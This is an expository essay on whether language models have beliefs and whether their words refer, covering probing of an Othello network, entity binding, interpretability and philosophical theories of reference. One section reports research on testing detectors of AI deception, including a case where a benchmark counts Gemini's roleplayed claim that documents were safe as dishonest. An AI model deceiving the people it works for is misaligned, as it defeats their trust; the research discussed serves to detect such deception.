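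- A transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model sees only what one innocent player could see. Is a certain other player a werewolf?
- A description of a social-science experiment with two conditions. Will the average result be higher in condition A than in condition B?

For each case, the model gave 16 answers to 16 separate prompts. Three were reports of probability: a number, a choice between five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve specified the stakes in one of three ways, as in this example:

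| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one |

These instructions call for the same decision. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 1/5. The same calculation applies to the costs. Smolin and Wilder also used stakes equivalent to thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

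They then supposed that the model had a degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, about each case. For each decision *j*, the chance of a yes depends on *z* like this:

logit Pr(yes) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* · logit(*z*), with β*ⱼ* > 0

Here logit(*z*) is the log odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)). Requiring β*ⱼ* to be positive is a *monotonicity constraint*, which means that a higher degree of belief must always make a yes more likely. Without some such restriction the test would be uninformative, because a single number with enough digits can encode any set of answers.

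The size of β*ⱼ* determines how sharply the decision depends on the belief. If a yes and a no are equally likely at *z* = 0.2, for example, the formula gives these chances of a yes:

| Degree of belief | β = 0.3 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 98% |

Weak models' answers rose slowly and noisily with *z*, more like the middle column. Strong models' answers came closer to the last column, where the decision switches at a threshold.

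Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. In each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability reports and predicted the thirteen decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the reports. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for the least capable models.

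Smolin and Wilder could still predict the strong models when they fitted the formula without any data from the framing or domain they were testing, but their predictions for weak models got worse. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the reported probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Once *z* was known, these models' decisions revealed little more about whether the patient was ill, so *z* left out little of the information the models had extracted.

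Weak models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent threshold, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder did not conclude that weak models have no beliefs. The weak models' answers to all three framings still varied with *z*, though these models did not seem to treat it as a probability.

This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models meets the interpretationist's standard of prediction, at least for one-off decisions like these. But Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. A machine that looked up its answers in a suitable table would pass the same test. Even in an ordinary model, *z* need not correspond to anything that persists from one answer to the next, because the model reasons separately for each answer.

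The experiment also doesn't show what the beliefs are about. All 16 prompts describe the patient in the same words, so we can't tell whether the model would give matching answers if a prompt described the same patient differently.

### A network that learned Othello

Researchers first looked for states that match such attributions in much simpler networks. The best-known experiments, from 2022 and 2023, used Othello, a game played on a board of 64 squares. Two players take turns placing discs, one playing black and the other white. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs are flipped to that player's colour.

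Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", without the rules or any description of the board or the two colours of disc, and had to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. When they trained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

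We can predict this network's play by attributing beliefs about the board to it. If we say of square D5 that the network takes it to hold a black disc, we can work out which moves it will treat as legal. Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to these attributed beliefs. As the network processes a move, each of its eight layers produces a list of 512 numbers, called *activations*. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something they already know, here the contents of a square, from the activations alone. For each possible answer, a *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

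Linear probes trained to tell black, white and empty squares apart were wrong more than 20% of the time, while nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation for this gap than the one it had suggested, that the network stored the board in some complicated form. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes were then right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white.

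A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If we write black as +1 and white as −1, the colour of a disc is *m* × *t*:

| Turn | Network's coding | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
| black (+1) | yours (−1) | white (−1) |
| white (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
| white (−1) | yours (−1) | black (+1) |

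A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but can't multiply them, so it can't compute the colour from them. The network didn't need to compute the colour, because the rules of Othello are the same for both players.

Suppose the disc on D5 stays black for ten moves. The report "The network takes D5 to hold a black disc" remains true and useful throughout, but the network's coding of the square changes at every move. As Armstrong says of our reports about dogs, this report uses our own words for both the object and the property. Our word "black" applies to the same discs as the network's "mine" on black's turns and its "yours" on white's turns. Stich doubted that we could find the right words for a dog's beliefs, but researchers who began by describing the Othello network's coding with "black" and "white" found that "mine" and "yours" fit it very well.

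*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended this work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and also found evidence that such models can learn the layout of the board.

### Why reading a state does not show that the network uses it

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes two ways an accurate probe could mislead researchers in the case of Othello. The network might store only the list of moves, while the probe learns the rules during its own training and uses them to reconstruct the board. Or the activations might contain information about the board that the network never uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the first concern about the nonlinear probes of 2022, because a more powerful probe can reconstruct more of the board itself.

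Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a *floor*, meaning the best score obtainable from simple facts about the input. For Othello, the simple facts are which player placed each disc, ignoring all the flips. These alone predict 80% of squares correctly. Garg then calculates how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score the probe closes:

(probe − floor) / (perfect score − floor)

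The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, below the 80% baseline that comes from ignoring flips. As a share of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, its result was (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.3. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92% of the gap above a similar baseline, so the network must have tracked the flips.

Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of the chatbot Llama 2. The probes were 94 to 98% accurate, but Garg found that a classifier given only the text of the conversations scored 92 to 98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't settle whether the model represents its user at all, let alone forms beliefs about them. By contrast, probes trained to detect whether comparisons between numbers are true were 97% accurate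 on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier that used only the wording was no better than chance.

Even when a probe's accuracy is far above the baseline, it shows only that the information is present. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses it. Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello network's activations until the probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board.

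Nanda and colleagues did the same by simple addition:

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *v* is the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" on one square, and α sets the size of the push. In 1,000 tests, they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 2.72 errors without the push and 0.10 with it. They also "erased" a disc by pushing towards "empty", which left 0.02 errors.

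Both groups had to change several layers. Li and colleagues explained that later layers would otherwise pick up traces of the original board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the board to scratch paper that the network fills in gradually and uses along the way. We may therefore be able to read the board from a single layer but need to change several to control it.

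*MetaOthello* (2026) found another reason to prefer interventions in networks that had learned more than one version of the rules. A probe's directions for one version could be only moderately similar to those for another, yet change the network's moves almost as well in the other. Similarity between two states is therefore a poor guide to whether the network uses them in the same way.

The interventions show that the Othello network has an internal representation of the board, but not that it relies on this representation for everything. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggested that it may use a shortcut when few squares are empty, since most of those will be legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the network's late moves, so it seems to use both the shortcut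 and the board representation.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board position when they learn a new task. They gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a few examples, and checked how they labelled the rest. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a network of the same type as Li's scored 0.70, and one with the same design but no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71.

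The networks that Vafa and colleagues studied tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong. The reconstructed board still had exactly the right legal moves, so the network had recovered enough of the position for its original task.

These results are compatible with the successful interventions, because a network can use its representation of the board to choose a move without using it for anything else. This limited use is a reason not to call the representation a belief, as with the plover's broken-wing display.

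### How language models keep track of who has what

A language model that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" has to store which drink or food goes with which person. Researchers call this *binding*. Work before 2025, mostly on lists of two or three pairs, suggested that models do it by position. When asked what Joe loves, a model would find the second pair and retrieve the other item in it.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 and found that position was only one of three methods. To separate them, they gave a model two versions of a list:

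- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Altered: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activations from the last word of the altered text into the model while it was processing the original. The question now comes from one text and the list from the other, so each method leads to a different answer:

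| What the copied activations specify | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair ("second") | jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer ("pie") | pie |

A method that relies on the name can't answer every question, because these models process text from left to right. When a model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it has not yet reached "tea", so it can't store anything about tea at "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it must first use "tea" to retrieve a pointer back to "Tim".

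The models relied on position for pairs near the beginning or end of a long list. In the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of their behaviour, and they compensated with names and pointers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three methods in one formula, which predicted the models' next word with 95% agreement.

The model can pick out the same man as Tim or as the fourth person on the list. Whichever method it uses, "The model takes Tim to love tea" is true and predicts the same answer for the original text. This attribution therefore leaves out a difference much like the one between Ralph's two ways of thinking of Ortcutt. The two methods lead to different answers only when someone interferes with the model.

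Models also have to update what they have stored, for example if Tim gives his tea to Ann. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced this to a small group of *attention heads*, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier words. An attention head selects which words to draw from by comparing a "query" from the current word with "keys" from earlier ones. They found the binding information in both queries and keys in Google's Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in Meta's Llama models. The two families can produce the same behaviour by somewhat different means, like Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally.

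*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test of whether models label each pair with an abstract tag, such as "pair 0" or "pair 1". The experimenters average the model's activations over many questions about the first pair, then do the same for the second. When the model gets a question about the first pair, they subtract the first average from its activations and add the second. If the model uses tags, it should then give the second pair's answer. They test this on names they left out of the averages, so a successful swap can't depend on anything specific to a particular name.

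### From stored information to belief

Binding shows how a model connects Ann with ale, but not whether it believes that Ann loves ale, since it might only be supposing so for the sake of a story. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argued that researchers should pursue *propositional interpretability*, which means finding out a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as its beliefs and goals. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even after finding the whole proposition, researchers need to know the system's attitude to it, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

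Chalmers's long-term goal is a *thought logger*, a program that would record all of a system's most relevant attitudes as they change. It would need to cover both currently active beliefs, which a neural network holds in its activations, and standing beliefs, which it holds in its weights. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows for "generalised" attitudes that even a thermostat could have, such as representing the room as 60 degrees and aiming for 70.

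The project grew out of a disagreement in the 1970s over how to interpret a stranger. Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only the stranger's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about him, including what goes on in his brain. Chalmers concentrates on methods that use internal states.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that looking inside a model will not settle which attitude an internal state is. Their main example is the difference between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A builder may believe that a ladder is probably safe but accept that it is unsafe, and so refuse to climb it. Both states influence behaviour and fit in with other information, so a probe could detect either. To tell them apart, we have to change the situation,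 because a belief should respond to evidence but not to a change in the stakes alone, whereas what someone accepts depends on the stakes.

They also point out that researchers choose a probe's labels. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones may instead detect whether experts widely believe a sentence, if the true sentences in the training examples are usually also the ones experts believe. Researchers can easily start with the wrong concept, as they did with "black" before trying "mine".

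Friedman and Duede compare the situation to research on electric fish. Biologists had studied how the fish's nervous system responds to electrical signals spread over its whole body. They realised that prey produces signals covering a much smaller area only after they watched the fish hunt. When they tested these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

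Probes and interventions are still useful if the argument is right, but researchers need behavioural evidence to know what to look for. Smolin and Wilder's experiment provides some of this, because it varies the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. In the strongest models, a single degree of belief predicted the decisions at every level of stakes, as we would expect of belief rather than acceptance. But the stakes were only described in the prompts, and the experiment did not test whether the models would respond properly to new evidence.

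### Why it is harder than with people or animals

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) examine how to test a tool that detects when an AI system is deceiving someone. Such a test needs clear examples of deception, and a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker believes it is false. Like Dennett, they are willing to attribute a belief wherever doing so predicts behaviour. Even by this liberal standard, they found beliefs harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals, for three reasons.

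Models' beliefs depend heavily on context, and models easily start roleplaying when a prompt describes a situation. In one test, a prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret agent guarding documents after a possible break-in, and had the US president ask whether the documents were safe. Gemini said they were, writing in the style of a novel and describing how it snapped to attention. A widely used benchmark counts this answer as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction. When asked to stop roleplaying after prompts from this benchmark, it almost always identified itself as Google's model again.

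The same request rarely worked when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. Smith and colleagues concluded that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its statement "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

Models' goals are also uncertain. We explain behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and actions, and if we know two of these we can often infer the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so we can infer a good deal about its beliefs from what it does. With a language model we may have to guess the beliefs and the goals together, and Armstrong and Mindermann's results are most troublesome when we have to do this.

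The last difficulty is that a model in an ordinary conversation only produces text. If a man says that the ice on a pond is safe but walks around the pond, we take his walking as better evidence of what he believes. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is not obvious which statement to trust. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act, for example by writing and running software, though the behaviour of such models also has more possible explanations.

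Smolin and Wilder avoided part of the second difficulty by telling the models what to aim for. They also separated decisions from reports of probability, though both were text. Their method did not address roleplay. If a model were playing a doctor who always suspects kidney disease, its 16 answers could be coherent and reveal only the doctor's beliefs.

### A test that would separate the two

No experiment described so far combines Smolin and Wilder's method with an intervention, but an experiment could. In a game of Werewolf with two werewolves still alive, a model's decisions might suggest that it gives a player called Jamie a 15% chance of being one of them. Researchers could use many other games to train a probe to read this inferred degree of belief from the model's activations. They would check that the probe does better than a classifier given only the transcript. Then they would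 push the activations towards the value for 40% and see what the model does.

If the model uses this state as its degree of belief about Jamie, we can predict the results in advance:

| Question | Before, at 15% | After, at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Six decisions with stakes equivalent to thresholds of 5% or 10% | yes | yes |
| Six decisions with stakes equivalent to thresholds of 20% or 33.3% | no | yes |
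| How likely is Jamie to be a werewolf? | about 15% | about 40% |
| Total of the chances it gives the other players | about 1.85 | about 1.6 |

The prediction in the last row follows because the players' probabilities of being a werewolf should add up to two, the number of werewolves. It is the most demanding prediction because the probe wasn't trained on anything about the other players. If the model lowers its probabilities for them, it is using its estimate for Jamie in further reasoning.

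If only the reported percentage changed, the researchers would have found a state that controls what the model says about Jamie's chances but does not guide its decisions. If they found no state that shifted the answers together, the attribution would still predict the model's behaviour just as well. What it attributes to the model might then be like the chess program's habit of bringing out its queen early, which no single part of the program produces. A failed search would not prove this, because the researchers might have chosen the wrong labels, as happened with the first probes for Othello.

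Models that write out their reasoning complicate the test, because the written text may carry part of the belief. Researchers would need to make the change before the reasoning starts and keep it in place until the model answers. They could also ask for answers without written reasoning and see whether the results differ.

One more variation would test whether the state is tied to Jamie or to the name. If Jamie was the last player to speak, the researchers could ask, after the push, about "the player who spoke last". If the model suspected that player too, it would have connected the name and the description with the same player. If it suspected Jamie but not the last speaker, it would be in the same position as Ralph with Ortcutt.

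## Whether referring to things makes a system an agent

A language model that has read about Tim and his tea can write about Tim, and it is natural to say that it refers to him. Whether this implies that the model is an agent depends on what we mean by "refer", which we use in two ways. We say that Marlowe was referring to Queen Elizabeth, and we also say that the word "Shakespeare" on page 13 of a biography refers to the poet, even though the page has no beliefs or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald therefore distinguish an agent's referring from a *word-token's* referring, where a token is a single written or spoken occurrence of a word.

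Even when the speaker is a person, what she refers to can differ from what her words refer to. In an example from Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a neighbour admires a wolfhound and says, "That deerhound is beautiful." She is referring to the wolfhound, but "deerhound" applies only to another breed. Philosophers call what she does *speaker reference* and what her words do *semantic reference*.

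### The photocopier

Lederman and Mahowald use a photocopier to show how little a token needs in order to refer. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the token refers to the poet, and so do the tokens in every printed copy of the book. If a loose page flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it by accident, the names on the copies still refer. Lederman and Mahowald call the biographer's reference *basic* and the copies' reference *derivative*. They stipulate that only agents produce tokens with basic reference. A token with derivative reference needs only a suitable causal chain back to a token with basic reference.

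They apply this distinction to *bibliotechnism*, their version of an idea from the psychologist Alison Gopnik. According to bibliotechnism, language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If so, anything a model writes can have only derivative meaning. This is easy to accept when a model copies a passage, but models also write sentences that nobody has written before.

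Simpler machines show how a new sentence might inherit its meaning. A machine that picked words at random from human texts would copy each word, and each copy would keep its reference. But Lederman and Mahowald judge that if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like letters formed in sand by the wind. A second machine might take a human sentence and replace each name with another name from its texts. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, so it must mean something, even if nobody has ever thought it before. The name comes from one text and the structure from another, and the machine reliably preserves both.

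Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar on a larger scale. A model preserves *intelligibility*, where a string of words is intelligible in a language if someone could understand it in line with that language's conventions. Language models pass their test, which is roughly that a model trained on intelligible text should reliably produce intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish should produce gibberish. A model's sentences can therefore refer to things, and be true or false of them, even if the model is no more an agent than a photocopier is.

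### A name that nobody had used before

A model's use of a new name is harder to explain as copying from its training texts. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training texts had called him that, so it can't have copied the reference from them.

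In their second example, a model has to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe the picture using those names. No earlier text could have referred to those parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them.

If the new names have only derivative reference, that reference must come from some human's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might have supplied it.

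After a model has learned to predict text, its makers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers, and some philosophers think this ties its words to human intentions. But models without this extra training also produce text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect these models could do the naming task well enough too.

The reference might instead come from the intentions of the model's makers. A very precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has thought about, because its makers intended its numbers to stand for whatever the temperature is. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. On this view, only the chatbot's new names would refer to anything, which they find odd. Dennett might find it less odd, since in his vending machine example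 the machine's states come to be about different coins when its owners put it to a new use.

The person who writes the prompt might intend the new name to refer to whoever best fits the text around it. To rule this out, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a machine that generates prompts at random and happens to produce the one they used. They judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything. But by their own account, a prompt produced this way would mean nothing as a whole, like the random sentence about Shakespeare. Many people will have no clear intuition about what a reply to it refers to.

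The remaining option is that a text's meaning depends on its reader. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed, roughly, that a text means whatever would give its interpreter the most knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the best option for bibliotechnists. It rightly denies meaning to writing made by the wind, since we learn nothing from it. But suppose a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and its croak sounded like the English word "rain". We could learn about tomorrow's weather from the croak, but it would not be a word for rain.

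None of these objections is conclusive. If we accept them, three options remain:

- The model has intentions, and introduced the name much as a person would.
- A name can acquire a reference without anyone intending it to.
- "Marion Starlight" does not refer to anyone.

### What the invented name is evidence for

According to the philosopher Saul Kripke's standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it for a certain individual. A model with intentions could introduce the name "Marion Starlight" by intending it to refer to Robespierre, or to whomever the name "Robespierre" refers to.

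Interpretationists already have a reason to credit models with intentions. Suppose we tell a model that someone called Lu is a professor of French history, then ask about Lu. We can expect it to say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. This is easy to predict if we suppose that the model believes what we told it, but nobody could predict it by working through the model's weights. Attributing beliefs this way can work even when the model makes things up. If it says, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can expect it to put Lu's office in Cambridge.

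Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that if models do have these attitudes, Kripke's theory explains their new names without any changes. They add that the new names are some evidence that models have attitudes, since anyone who denies that models have them must either revise the theory of meaning or say that the names don't refer. They have some sympathy with the view that the names don't refer, and they don't claim that models are conscious.

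In this argument, the model's intentions explain why the name refers. The argument is not that referring to Robespierre makes the model an agent. It also depends on our confidence that the name refers to him. Most of what the model wrote also fits Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and died on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, that is probably due to something besides a rough fit with the text.

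### Reference without intentions

Several philosophers think that a model's words can refer to things without depending on the model's beliefs about those things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. Gödel actually proved it, so Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, but Luke has still said something false about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen explain that Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

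Neither a model nor Luke has ever met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether the model belongs to the speech community. They imagine a man called Izzy who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to other people only by a text screen. If Izzy learned to write fairly normal messages, we would probably count him as a member of the community, and his word "Peano" would refer to Peano.

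Izzy's case shows that isolation doesn't always prevent reference, but he presumably has intentions, so it doesn't show that reference is possible without them. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that membership may require a lightweight intention to use words as others do, the kind that children have and ants lack. They leave open whether models could have it. They also set aside whether a model itself refers, as a speaker does.

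Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, thinks the condition is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. A person can do this by intending to refer to whomever the others refer to, without knowing who that is. She needs no further intention each time she uses the name, so long as she doesn't decide to use it differently. Koch argues that training can keep a language model's uses in line without any such intention, because its makers designed it to use words as its training texts do. Its names would then keep their reference even if, as he assumes, it has no mental states.

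Green is less willing to drop the requirement that a speaker intend to refer. If someone used the name "Barack Obama" and then told us she had not intended to refer to anybody, we would doubt that she had referred to him. Green reaches the same conclusion about models with a different argument. The philosopher J. L. Austin called uttering words as part of a language, in keeping with its grammar, a *phatic act*. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can still perform one if he knows which word is the noun and which is the verb. His sentence still means that the dog barks, whereas dust that settled in the same shape would mean nothing. Green argues that because language models are sensitive to grammar, their words have their usual meaning whether or not the models grasp it.

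These accounts can explain why a model's word "Robespierre" refers to Robespierre. They are less helpful with "Marion Starlight", a name with no earlier use for the model to continue and no usual meaning to keep. Koch suggests that a model could introduce a name by giving a description, as Kripke's theory allows. But on that theory somebody has to stipulate that the name will stand for whoever fits the description, and it is hard to see how a system without mental states could stipulate anything.

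### The argument that a model's words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that even a model's familiar words refer. They argue as follows:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. So what language models produce has no meaning.

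Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. What she said still seems false, apparently because she meant the animal. They extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and Sita's intentions determine which kind of English she is speaking.

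These intentions can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye examine how models process text. A model first breaks the text into short pieces and replaces each with a number. The letters "bat" get the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. From this they conclude that nothing in the model gives its word "bat" one meaning rather than the other. They add that engineers use the same kind of network for brain scans and proteins, and that nothing in such a network identifies its input as language.

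But the fixed number is only the first step in the calculation. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each later layer updates a word's activations using the words before it. The activations for "bat" can therefore differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. Researchers could investigate whether these activations also represent the two kinds of bat. If changing them made the model write about willow and batsmen instead of wings, the researchers would have found an inner difference that explains what the model writes. That is much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that nothing ties this inner state to real bats, but they would then need to explain what ties Sita's concepts to bats and why a model could not have something similar.

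Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning because a photocopier preserves the meaning of the original, but they deny that a model does the same, contrary to Lederman and Mahowald and a similar proposal by Pepp (2025). They argue from an imagined community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar and word patterns as English but completely different meanings. A model trained on English* would plausibly learn the same weights and produce the same text as one trained on English. They infer that models respond only to statistical patterns and not to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from a page of English* as from a page of English, and the copies would differ in meaning because the originals did. If photocopies have meaning despite this, it is unclear why a model's text should not.

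Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers only pretend that a model's words mean something, as we might with a trail left by an ant. They call the result *ersatz* meaning and agree that it can be useful. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and a model answers that a bat can, we learn something by taking "bat" to stand for the animal. If they are right, though, "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre only in our pretence.

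### As-if, derived and intrinsic intentionality

The philosopher John Searle drew a similar distinction between real and pretended mental states. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote three examples he gave in 1992. A man who has drunk nothing all day is thirsty, and Searle calls this *intrinsic* intentionality. A lawn that nobody has watered for a week is "thirsty" only because it is in a condition in which we would be thirsty, which he calls *as-if* intentionality. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls this *derived* intentionality, which is real but comes from the people who use the language.

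Dennett replied that our own intentionality is also derived. In *The Intentional Stance* he imagined someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect her hibernating body. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers she can't foresee, so she designs it to form its own plans. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are still only derived from hers, then ours are derived too, because natural selection designed us as survival machines for our genes. He would not count the lawn as a believer, though, just as he did not count the lectern as one.

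Cappelen and Dever make a similar argument from language. Alex, for example, thinks that quarks come in three colours, but she could think this only after learning the word "quark" from people who already used it, so the content of her thought comes from outside her. If she still has beliefs, a model whose words get their content from human writing may have them too.

Searle had said that by "intrinsic" he meant only real, as opposed to merely apparent or derived, and that he wasn't denying mental states can depend on a person's surroundings. This weakens the argument based on where Alex's words came from. It also means we can't decide whether a model is more like the man or the lawn just by finding out where its words got their meaning.

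### What agency requires beyond predictable behaviour

Cappelen and Dever think that the best way to decide is to start from simple observations. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add a series of connections between mental states, including these:

- Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
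- Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever conclude that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents. Someone might accept that a chatbot has answered a question about Spain but deny that it knows Spain's capital. They reply that we could not find out what other people know if we refused to infer knowledge from correct answers.

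They treat these connections as evidence, not definitions, so a machine like Block's does not refute them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be in the same position. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the mere possibility of Block's machine settles the matter. But we trust the evidence against Jones because we know a lot about other murders. We learned how answers relate to knowledge and intentions by dealing with people and animals, and we have no machine already known to be an agent that we could use to check whether the same connections hold.

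Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. In *Deflating Deflationism*, they propose that we accept people's ordinary attributions of beliefs and desires to chatbots unless we find something that defeats them, and they examine two possible defeaters.

A model that fails to generalise may lack the ability it appeared to have. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, we suspect that she has memorised the answers. But a failure counts against an ability only if no other explanation is equally good. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, not letter by letter. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limitation of perception rather than thought.

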